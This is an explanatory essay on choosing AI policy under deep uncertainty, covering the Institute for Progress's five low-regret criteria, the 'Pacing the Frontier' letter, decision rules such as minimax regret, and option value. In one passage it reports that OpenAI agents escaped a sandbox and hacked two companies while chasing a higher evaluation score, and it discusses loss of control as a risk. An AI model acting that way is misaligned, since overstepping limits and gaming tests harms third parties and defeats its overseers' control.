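# How to choose AI policies now, while the size of the risk is unknown

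## What are the five criteria, and what problem do they address?

The five criteria are tests for choosing government policies on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published them on 6 August 2026 in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report on AI systems that carry out AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed that US policymakers use the criteria to screen near-term measures, those a government might take before anyone knows whether it will need stronger rules. They then recommended 23 measures that they think pass.

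### Automated AI R&D, pacing and diffusion

Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. IFP applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and reserves "fully automated" for AI systems running the whole process. Partial automation is already routine. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. The worry is that full automation could create a feedback loop, which many writers call recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models designs and trains the next faster than people could, capabilities might climb faster than anyone can test or control them.

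Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, especially of automated AI R&D. People use the word for anything from a limit on one kind of experiment to a near halt. IFP uses it to mean the capacity to limit the speed of automated AI research, which it would do by moving computing power and staff from the riskiest work to other uses.

Diffusion is the spread of existing AI capabilities into use by people, firms and governments, such as when a hospital starts using a model already on the market. When a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) sets thousands of AI agents to work on its next model, that is not diffusion. A policy can slow one of these activities without affecting the other, and it can slow the wrong one by accident.

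### Deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where one can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. In one of his examples, champagne producers always lose some bottles to bursting, but they know from past experience roughly what share will burst, so they can treat the loss as a cost of doing business. Fully automated AI R&D has never happened, so nobody has a similar record for it.

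Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or on the model that would give them. Forecasts from 2026 show both kinds of disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. That is the year in which more than half of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists, if this happens at all. The institute asked separately for the probability that it would happen before 2100, so an expert who thinks it may not happen this century has a later date overall. The institute's definition of AGI is also demanding, since a system has to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

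The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a nearer milestone, the "automated coder". A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within three months of the project publishing the model behind the forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update. IFP cites a third estimate, from a simple model by the research organisation METR, in which AI does over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

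These dates are forecasts of different events, so one person could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050. But she would have to believe that some twenty years separate a machine that replaces programmers from one that replaces nearly every other office worker. That gap seems implausible to people who expect a strong feedback loop, but not to those who expect shortages of data, computing power or good ideas. More surveys would not settle this, because the two groups' probabilities follow from different views of how the process works.

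### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can cheaply change how it develops, but doesn't know what change is needed. By the time the harm is obvious, industries, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

With AI, acting too early would mean basing rules on a guess and perhaps giving up large benefits, such as the faster economic growth and new cures for diseases that IFP mentions. Acting too late could be worse than in Collingridge's account, because the interval between clear evidence and serious harm might be very short. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in AI's hacking skills. Fist and colleagues consider a future in which jumps of that size come every week or every day. In that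 future, a legislature that waited for proof would have no time to draft a law.

They also see a political risk in waiting. If harms appear suddenly, the public will demand action, and politicians without a prepared plan may adopt whatever proposal is available. IFP's example is the ban on new AI data centres proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would slow AI research but also deny computing power to every other use of AI.

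Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to detect and reverse. IFP's approach is similar. It relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. IFP proposes building the means to slow AI research now and deciding later whether to use them.

### The letter that prompted the report

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatories had passed 1,300 by the time IFP's report appeared nine days later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

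According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

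The letter is a few sentences long, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need a way to buy time. Competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

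The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

The letter may not represent the industry as a whole. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the day of publication with headcounts from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, had signed. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate.

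The statement was worded loosely enough for people with very different fears to sign it. Mowshowitz defends this as necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superhuman AI would probably be fatal, calls it soft-pedalling. He says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that the signatories obscured this disagreement by saying that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". His figures are a polemical summary and don't come from a survey. Still, a government would act very differently depending on which estimate it took seriously.

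### Three claims and IFP's verdicts

The signatories gave no evidence, so IFP had to reconstruct their argument before testing it. In a companion post for the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Fist and Khan find three claims implicit in the letter: that frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to address those risks. The first claim is stronger than the statement the employees signed, which was that companies *believe they could be* close.

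The Institute for Progress considers the claim about closeness uncertain but says it has empirical support. It wrote "some empirical support" in the 6 August edition and dropped "some" in the web edition. The support concerns two skills that AI research requires.

For software engineering, IFP relies on METR's "time horizons", which measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take a human. IFP says these horizons double about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so IFP's figure understates the recent pace.

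The evidence is weaker for research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days. But only two humans took part, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

None of this establishes that AI progress as a whole has sped up. Anthropic's measurements put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP acknowledges that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress if computing power runs short or research effort brings diminishing returns.

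IFP is less confident that the risks are serious. It finds this claim difficult to measure and dependent on qualitative argument, and says only that it cannot rule it out. It defines serious risks as acute threats to national security or public safety, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. Automation could make such threats arrive sooner, leaving defenders less time, or it could reduce human oversight of the systems. IFP has three main worries. Attackers could gain new abilities before defences exist, with engineered viruses as the clearest case. Developers could lose control of their models. A company's private systems could also get so far ahead of everyone else's that the company acquires outsized power. The Hugging Face break-in is real evidence of lost control, on a small scale. OpenAI's monitoring failed, but the model was still on OpenAI's servers and the company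 could switch it off.

IFP is most guarded about pacing itself, even though it wrote a plan for it. In the report, it concludes that whether pacing is worthwhile depends on how governments carry it out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say more directly that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", especially since governments might regulate badly.

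### The five criteria

The criteria make sense in the light of that doubt. Someone who cannot tell whether a slowdown will prove wise should start with measures she would be content to have taken either way. IFP calls such measures "low-regret", regret being the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. In paraphrase, the Institute for Progress proposes that any intervention should:

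1. target only those AI development activities that could lead to harm that is both serious and irreversible;
2. slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its dangers turn out to be unlikely;
4. avoid putting the more cautious AI companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid setting up a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

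A policy has to pass all five. The examples that follow show what each would keep out.

A law requiring a federal licence for every AI product, including spelling correctors and tax assistants, would fail the first criterion because most of those products could do no lasting damage. IFP defines "serious" but not "irreversible". The criterion also needs a charitable reading, since IFP itself recommends monitoring wastewater for pathogens and speeding up permits for power lines, neither of which targets AI development. Presumably the criterion limits only the restrictions a policy may impose and doesn't apply to what a government builds.

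The proposed ban on data centres fails the second criterion. Data centres train new models and run existing ones for customers, and a ban would hold back both.

An immediate six-month halt to all frontier training would fail the third criterion. The halt might seem worthwhile in hindsight if the dangers proved real, but otherwise the country would have given up half a year of progress for nothing. Because of the "or" in this criterion, an expensive measure can still pass if its other benefits justify the expense. For instance, IFP wants $80 million a year for a federal early-warning system for pathogens, which would also be useful against natural epidemics.

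The fourth criterion is that a policy should not "systematically" disadvantage labs and countries that are careful. A speed limit on automated research that applied only to American companies would fail it, because Chinese developers would gain ground on a country that had chosen to be careful. The word "systematically" allows small burdens, such as filing an incident report. IFP also doesn't ask that policies reward caution.

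The fifth criterion concerns bodies such as a board that decides case by case who may train a frontier model and takes its advice from the largest developers. Such a board could easily become a means of keeping competitors out. IFP's wording covers only a *new* apparatus, but governments can also misuse powers they already have. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks, while the Trump administration was restricting frontier systems "with few rules or transparency". Read literally, the fifth criterion does not apply to that episode.

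### Preparation, and what has come of it so far

The criteria are for choosing preparatory measures, not a final system of regulation. A final system could hardly meet them, because any limit on dangerous research that is strict enough to matter will have drawbacks even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and some authority will need the power to enforce it.

IFP keeps the two stages apart. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI, to work out risk thresholds in advance. As an illustration rather than a proposal, IFP gives the example of an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Such a threshold resembles a trigger, which is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that brings a stronger policy into force. It is weaker than a trigger because crossing it would oblige officials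 only to *consider* shifting resources away from automated research. IFP does not argue that today's level of automation already justifies such a shift.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, welcomed the report. In *Import AI 468*, he compares present AI development to driving a car that has an accelerator and no brake. IFP wants, in effect, to fit a brake, which doesn't commit anyone to pressing it. Some opponents of the letter distrust even that preparation. thezvi mentions people who see any groundwork for a deal as the beginning of international tyranny, whatever the deal contains.

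IFP's 23 recommendations fall into seven areas: transparency about automated AI R&D, the government's capacity to understand and respond to it, a strategy for managing its risks, technology for verifying how others use their AI chips, resilience against cyber and biological threats, a longer US lead over China, and groundwork for international cooperation.

In August 2026, the bills that IFP cites as ways to enact its recommendations were still before Congress. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether the incidents involved internal use of a model. IFP expected another, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, to pass as part of the annual defence bill.

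Diplomacy has moved somewhat further. On 25 September the US government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. IFP recommends that the two governments use their talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

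## How can policies be compared when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

Officials who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still list what each policy would achieve if the danger proves small and if it proves large. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing from such a list, only some of which need probabilities. People who apply different rules to the same list can choose different policies.

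### Three rules and one example

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the standard framework. A decision maker has a list of options and a list of possible futures. Write w(c, s) for the payoff of option c in future s. She first strikes out any option that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Nearly all decision theorists accept this step. They disagree about how to choose among the options that remain, and three rules are prominent:

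- Under expected value, she weights each payoff by the probability p(s) of its future. She chooses the option c with the largest total of p(s) × w(c, s) over all futures.
- Under maximin, she ignores probabilities and compares worst cases. She chooses the c whose smallest w(c, s) is largest. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in a book of 1950.
- Under minimax regret, she also does without probabilities. Let B(s) be the best payoff that any available option gives in future s. The regret of c in that future is B(s) − w(c, s), and she chooses the c whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage suggested this rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book.

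The table below applies them to three AI policies, using invented numbers. Zero is the value of doing nothing about AI if no action turns out to have been needed.

| Policy | Payoff if risk is small | Payoff if risk is large | Regret if small | Regret if large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | 0 | 90 |
| Cheap preparation | −2 | −40 | 2 | 30 |
| Strict limits | −35 | −10 | 35 | 0 |

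A government that follows maximin chooses strict limits because their worst case is −35, compared with −40 for preparation and −100 for doing nothing. The worst case for strict limits is the future in which the danger was small and the country adopted limits it did not need. Preparation would score 33 points better in that future, but this does not affect the choice because maximin compares only worst cases.

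Under minimax regret the government chooses preparation, because the largest regrets are 90, 30 and 35.

If p is the probability that the risk is large, the expected value of doing nothing is −100p, that of preparation is −2 − 38p, and that of strict limits is −35 + 25p. Preparation has a higher expected value than doing nothing when p is above about 3%, and a higher one than strict limits when p is below about 52%.

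Calling preparation "robust" means that it is the best choice across this wide range of probabilities. An adviser who puts p at 5% and one who puts it at 50% disagree by a factor of ten, but both should recommend preparation, so the government can act without settling their dispute. An adviser at 1% would still recommend doing nothing, and one at 90% would still recommend strict limits.

A choice that does not depend on the probability can still depend on small changes in the estimated costs. Suppose strict limits cost 29 rather than 35 when the risk is small, a difference too fine for anyone to estimate. Their largest regret then falls to 29, and they become the minimax-regret choice. The range of probabilities in which preparation has the highest expected value shrinks only slightly, to between 3% and 47%.

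In everyday policy talk, "low-regret" also loosely describes a measure that nobody will be sorry to have paid for. Preparation meets that standard very well, with a regret of 2 if the risk is small. But Savage's regret also includes the loss from doing too little, and preparation has a regret of 30 if the risk is large. The table probably overstates that second figure because it treats the decision as final and so leaves out option value, which here is the chance to tighten the rules later.

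### Why not simply plan for the worst?

Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it can make evidence useless. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, gives the example of a medical planner who knows how often an existing treatment works and has trial results for a new one. Under maximin she keeps the old treatment even if every patient in the trial recovered, because the new one might still be worse and the old one guarantees a known success rate. Under minimax regret she adopts the new treatment roughly when it did better in the trial. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) prefers minimax regret to maximin for the same reason. This matters for AI because much of current policy consists of paying for tests and evaluations, which have little point if no result could change the decision.

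A government that cannot settle on one exact probability can still use a range. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed choosing the option whose worst expected value within the range is best. If all the advisers put p between 5% and 50%, those worst values are −50 for doing nothing, −21 for preparation and about −34 for strict limits, so preparation is again the best choice. It remains the best choice unless the top of the range goes above about 84%.

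*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) uses this version of maximin in a model of AI-generated content, where it leads to higher taxes on low-quality material and stricter caps. The paper presents this as the general effect of deep uncertainty, but the example suggests only that how strict the policy becomes depends on how extreme a probability the government is willing to consider.

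### An option nobody chooses can change the choice

Suppose the table also included a fourth policy, a moratorium on frontier development, with a payoff of −80 if the risk is small and 0 if it is large. Its largest regret is 80, so a government using minimax regret rejects it. But including it raises the best achievable payoff in the large-risk future from −10 to 0, which adds 10 to the regret of every other policy there. Preparation's largest regret rises to 40 while that of strict limits stays at 35, so the government switches from preparation to strict limits.

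So adding a moratorium to the options makes a government that preferred preparation to strict limits prefer strict limits instead, even though it doesn't want the moratorium. This can't happen under the other two rules, because adding the moratorium doesn't change the expected value or worst case of preparation or strict limits.

The comparison went wrong because, with the moratorium on the list, the best achievable payoff is 0 in both futures. Each policy's regret therefore equals the size of its loss, so minimax regret gives the same answer as maximin. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

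Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954. It rests on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether someone prefers A to B should not depend on whether C is available. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), violations are very widespread when people use minimax regret, so the moratorium example is not unusual.

Defenders have two replies. Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), denies that obeying the principle is a virtue in itself and thinks the context of a decision can legitimately matter. The other reply is that minimax regret obeys a weaker principle, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states as an axiom: adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones only if the new option is strictly the best in at least one future. A moratorium that did no better than strict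 limits in the large-risk future would not have changed the choice. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, this means nobody can swing the decision by adding a decoy that is worse than an existing option in every respect.

The second reply is useful but doesn't help much in politics, where the extreme proposals are usually the best ones in a future that somebody fears. If a moratorium is available and would prevent all the damage, preparation leaves more avoidable harm than it seemed to, and perhaps the government should take that into account. If Congress would never pass a moratorium, or other countries would ignore it, it should not be on the list. The argument is then about feasibility, and the advocates and opponents of, say, a ban on new data centres will not agree on that either. The sensible course is to compare the policies with and without the contested option and report whether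 the answer changes.

### Robust decision making

The rules above take the lists of policies and futures as given. Robust decision making is largely a method for improving those lists. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* gives its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. An analysis usually goes like this:

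1. Analysts, officials and the people affected agree on the goals, the available policies, the things nobody can predict, and a computer model that links them.
2. The analysts run each policy through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of the unpredictable things each time. They put no probabilities on the combinations.
3. They pick out the runs in which a policy fails and look for what the failures have in common. A policy on AI research might turn out, for example, to fail whenever capabilities jump within weeks and China has not joined in.
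4. The group compares the policies by their weaknesses. Probabilities return at this point as a question: how likely would the bad conditions have to be before another policy became preferable? The 3% and 52% in the example are answers to such a question.
5. The group revises the policies to cover the weaknesses, often by adding a trigger for stronger measures, and the analysts run the tests again.

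RAND has used the method for water supplies, energy and coastal protection. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods of this kind could also repair communication between experts, officials and the public, because people with different models of the world use them together.

A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), shows how the computation can be done. The researchers took 100 different model structures from the published literature and used them to derive candidate policies for cutting emissions. They then calculated each candidate's regret in the futures that all 100 structures produced, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They used expected values within each model, where they had probabilities for the inputs, and regret only for the choice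 between models, where they had no probabilities. Allowing for doubt about the models favoured faster cuts, so minimax regret does not always recommend the milder policy.

AI governance has made little use of this method so far. A forum post, *Rebooting AI Governance*, proposed using it, and Mengesha (2026) argues for it at greater length in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha thinks policies built on a forecast tend to fail either because people can't agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or because they agree on it and it turns out wrong. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for each scenario, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. This is robust decision making without the computer model, and Mengesha does not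 test any policies.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) does test some, though with minimax regret rather than the full RAND procedure. In his model, a frontier developer normally gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. AI advances over 18 months from automated coders to systems that outdo the top human experts. A regulator wants more safety research and must set the three shares in advance, without knowing how well safety research works.

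Gan wrote down 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes models more capable, among other things. The regulator may not reduce customers' services by more than a set share (11.5% in the main case) or delay any capability by more than 12 months. Among the fixed rules that respect both limits under all 13 possibilities, Gan chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under the rule than it would be under a regulator who knew which possibility was true.

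In the ten cases where safety research does not make models more capable, the chosen rule was at most 0.15 percentage points worse than the informed choice. This gap, called regret, was as high as 5.9 points in the remaining cases, assuming that customers can use all the computing power that becomes free after the 18 months. Knowing beforehand whether safety research makes models more capable would have removed the regret entirely, while knowing whether the research is productive would not have reduced it at all. A government could use a result like this to decide what to find out first.

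Gan's 13 cases don't vary how dangerous AI is, which is the uncertainty that matters most to governments. His main scenario assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe if nothing changes. In a separate check he lowered that figure to 25%, 10% and 5%, and it didn't change whether customers or capability researchers should give up computing power for safety research. So people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on that question, but they would also need to agree on other things, such as how much of a company's computing power goes to capability research. In the main case the answer can flip if that share is above 64%, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its computing power goes to everything other than serving paying customers.

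All these methods require someone to list the possible futures. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can do this completely for frontier AI, because there are relevant events that nobody has thought of. Running thousands of simulations helps with unforeseen combinations of known factors, but not with a factor that nobody put into the model.

### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted a rule of thumb for such cases in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that when the environment faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a modest version of the precautionary principle, because it only rules out one excuse for delay. Stronger versions require regulators to stop a risky activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

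The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that both action and inaction carry risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids both. A country that gives up nuclear power because of accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. With AI, a pause might delay medicines or let a less careful developer take the lead, while continuing might end in catastrophe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give a clear answer only when people overlook some of the risks. His objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, which already requires measures to be cost-effective. Nor is he against all precaution. *Dark Speculation* reports that he argued in 2023 that regulators must allow for uncertainty in Frank Knight's sense.

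The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), tried to rescue the idea by treating it as maximin for a restricted set of cases. Building on conditions from John Rawls, he would apply it only where:

- decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
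- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic, rather than merely imaginable.

These conditions prevent the paralysis, because the principle doesn't apply when acting and not acting could both lead to an unacceptable outcome.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime example of a technology for which governments should use maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. He reasons that experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe but nobody can quantify it precisely. He supports California's SB 1047, a bill on safety requirements for frontier developers, as a small step toward this. The governor vetoed the bill later in the month the article appeared.

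Tokson's argument fits Gardiner's condition about probabilities only awkwardly. He says the risks are too uncertain for precise figures, but he also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. (In the large survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question.) If the 10% estimate is reliable, a government can use expected value and does not need maximin. Tokson probably cites the survey to show that the danger is realistic, which is another of Gardiner's conditions, rather than to supply a number for calculations.

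Tokson has more trouble showing that people care little about the potential gains. Most people care about curing diseases or becoming much richer, so the condition fails for any policy that would give up most of what AI offers. It may hold for a light measure such as SB 1047, which would have required some paperwork and testing from developers. Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the lost innovation would probably outweigh the harms prevented. That is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with maximin, which ignores probabilities.

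The most serious difficulty with maximin is that making a disaster less likely doesn't improve the worst case unless the disaster is ruled out. If extinction remains possible under SB 1047, the worst case is the same with the bill as without it, and maximin gives no reason to prefer the bill. Tokson writes that regulation is justified if it reduces a catastrophic risk, but taken strictly, his rule would favour only a policy that rules out extinction, which would have to be far more drastic than the bill he supports. If no policy can rule it out, because some other country might build the system anyway, then all policies tie. The case for modest AI regulation is much stronger when it rests on expected value over a range of probabilities, or on regret.

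### Should governments use probability estimates at all?

Tokson was answering *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past events are similar to extinction by AI. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers do to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but nobody has such a model for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgement, but people's judgements of this risk differ enormously.

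In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

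Narayanan and Kapoor show why forecasters' records can't establish whom to trust about rare events. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to establish which was better under one common scoring method, and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell.

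They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a state should not limit people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would rule out much of existing law. He also thinks one can estimate the risk by splitting it into stages, such as someone building superhuman AI, the AI escaping human control and the AI then destroying humanity, and multiplying the probabilities. That makes the reasoning easier to follow but doesn't make the answer much more precise. If each of three stages could have a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

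The stronger reply is that a government's policy implies a position on the risk even if the government refuses to estimate it. In the example, doing nothing makes sense only if p is below about 3%, and strict limits make sense only if p is above about 52%. Officials who choose either policy without discussing probabilities shield their assumption about p from scrutiny. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus wrote in response to the essay, makes the related argument that explicit forecasts let people check afterwards who was right, at least about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that point. They object to forecasts of extinction but support forecasts of milestones, where forecasters do build up a record.

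Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the charge of betting by favoring policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, which is close to IFP's third criterion. Someone who chooses preparation in the example is betting only that p lies between 3% and 52%, which hardly requires a forecaster. One reader of the essay responded that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also help if it is high. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That is also an estimate, and they give no better basis for it than the forecasters do for theirs.

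In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the effects of AI policies are as uncertain as the risk, and that sometimes it isn't even clear whether a policy would help or harm. For instance, limiting who may build powerful models might prevent a catastrophe or make one more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor use this uncertainty to argue against cost-benefit analysis, but it is an equally strong objection to minimax regret, because one can't calculate a policy's regret without knowing roughly what the policy does.

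Whether a government can choose well without good probabilities depends on how much is at stake. If every loss in the large-risk column of the original table is multiplied by 100, preparation has the highest expected value only when p is between about 0.03% and 1.1%, and minimax regret leads to strict limits. The two medians from the tournament, 0.38% and 3%, then fall on opposite sides of the 1.1% threshold. The comparison is loose, because the tournament forecasts were about extinction and the payoffs are invented. But it suggests that people who agree on preparation when they imagine a bad accident may disagree when they imagine the end of civilisation, and the choice of policy then depends heavily on whose estimate is right.

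## Which harms are irreversible, and why should they come first?

A government that can correct its mistakes doesn't need to know the risks of AI precisely. It can allow a new system, watch what happens and tighten the rules if the results are bad. This method fails for irreversible harm, which nobody can undo later at any acceptable cost. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why such harm justifies extra caution, even from a decision maker who isn't averse to risk.

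### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner could either preserve or develop, such as a redwood forest that loggers want to clear. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown future benefits with their average and approves the project if the total is positive. Both papers found that this method approves irreversible projects too often when knowledge is going to improve, because clearing a forest now takes away the owner's option to decide later, when she knows more.

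An AI example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. A government must decide whether a company may release a system that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The system earns 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2 it also causes a harm of 70 in the second period, and researchers find out between the periods whether it will.

- Releasing now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 70 = 6.
- Never releasing is worth 0.
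- Waiting earns nothing in the first period. In the second, the government allows the release only if the system has turned out to be safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The government will know more in the second period than it does today, but an analyst who works with averages assumes it won't. She would approve the release now, because its average value, 6, is more than 0. She would also see no point in waiting, because a release in the second period has an average value of 10 − 14 = −4.

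Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for what she left out. Write E for an average over the possible futures. Option value is then

E[max(hold, release)] − max(E[hold], E[release]),

where "hold" and "release" stand for the second-period payoffs of each choice. In the first term the government chooses after learning the facts, and in the second it chooses beforehand, on averages. The example gives 8 − 0 = 8. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice she would have made in ignorance.

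Financial economists use a second measure, the gain from being allowed to postpone the decision, which is 8 − 6 = 2 here. Paul Mensink and Till Requate showed in 2005 that the two measures can differ, as they do here, although Fisher had argued that they are equivalent. The smaller figure is more useful for policy because it is the most the government should pay for the delay, on top of the first-period earnings it gives up.

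Waiting is the best choice only if the probability of harm is above about 17%. At 10%, for example, releasing now would be worth 13 and waiting 9. The analyst who uses averages would approve the release up to a probability of about 29%, so her omission changes the decision only when the probability is between about 17% and 29%.

### When the argument fails

Suppose the company could withdraw the system after the first period, before any harm occurred. Releasing at once would then be worth 10 + 8 = 18, far more than waiting. When a release is reversible, it is sensible to go ahead and monitor the results.

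The argument also fails if waiting brings no information. In the example, waiting without the research is worth 0, so the government should release. Weak research may not be enough either. If the research is a safety test that never condemns a safe system but misses some harmful ones, waiting for its result beats releasing now only if the test catches more than five in six harmful systems. A government that delays a release for evaluations is therefore relying on their quality, and it ought to be able to say what they could find.

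Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning, in which knowledge arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But much knowledge about AI comes from using it. If only use can reveal the harm, a small trial may be the best choice. A release at a tenth of the scale, with a tenth of the earnings and a tenth of the harm, is worth 7.8 if it settles the question, even if nobody can withdraw the trial copies.

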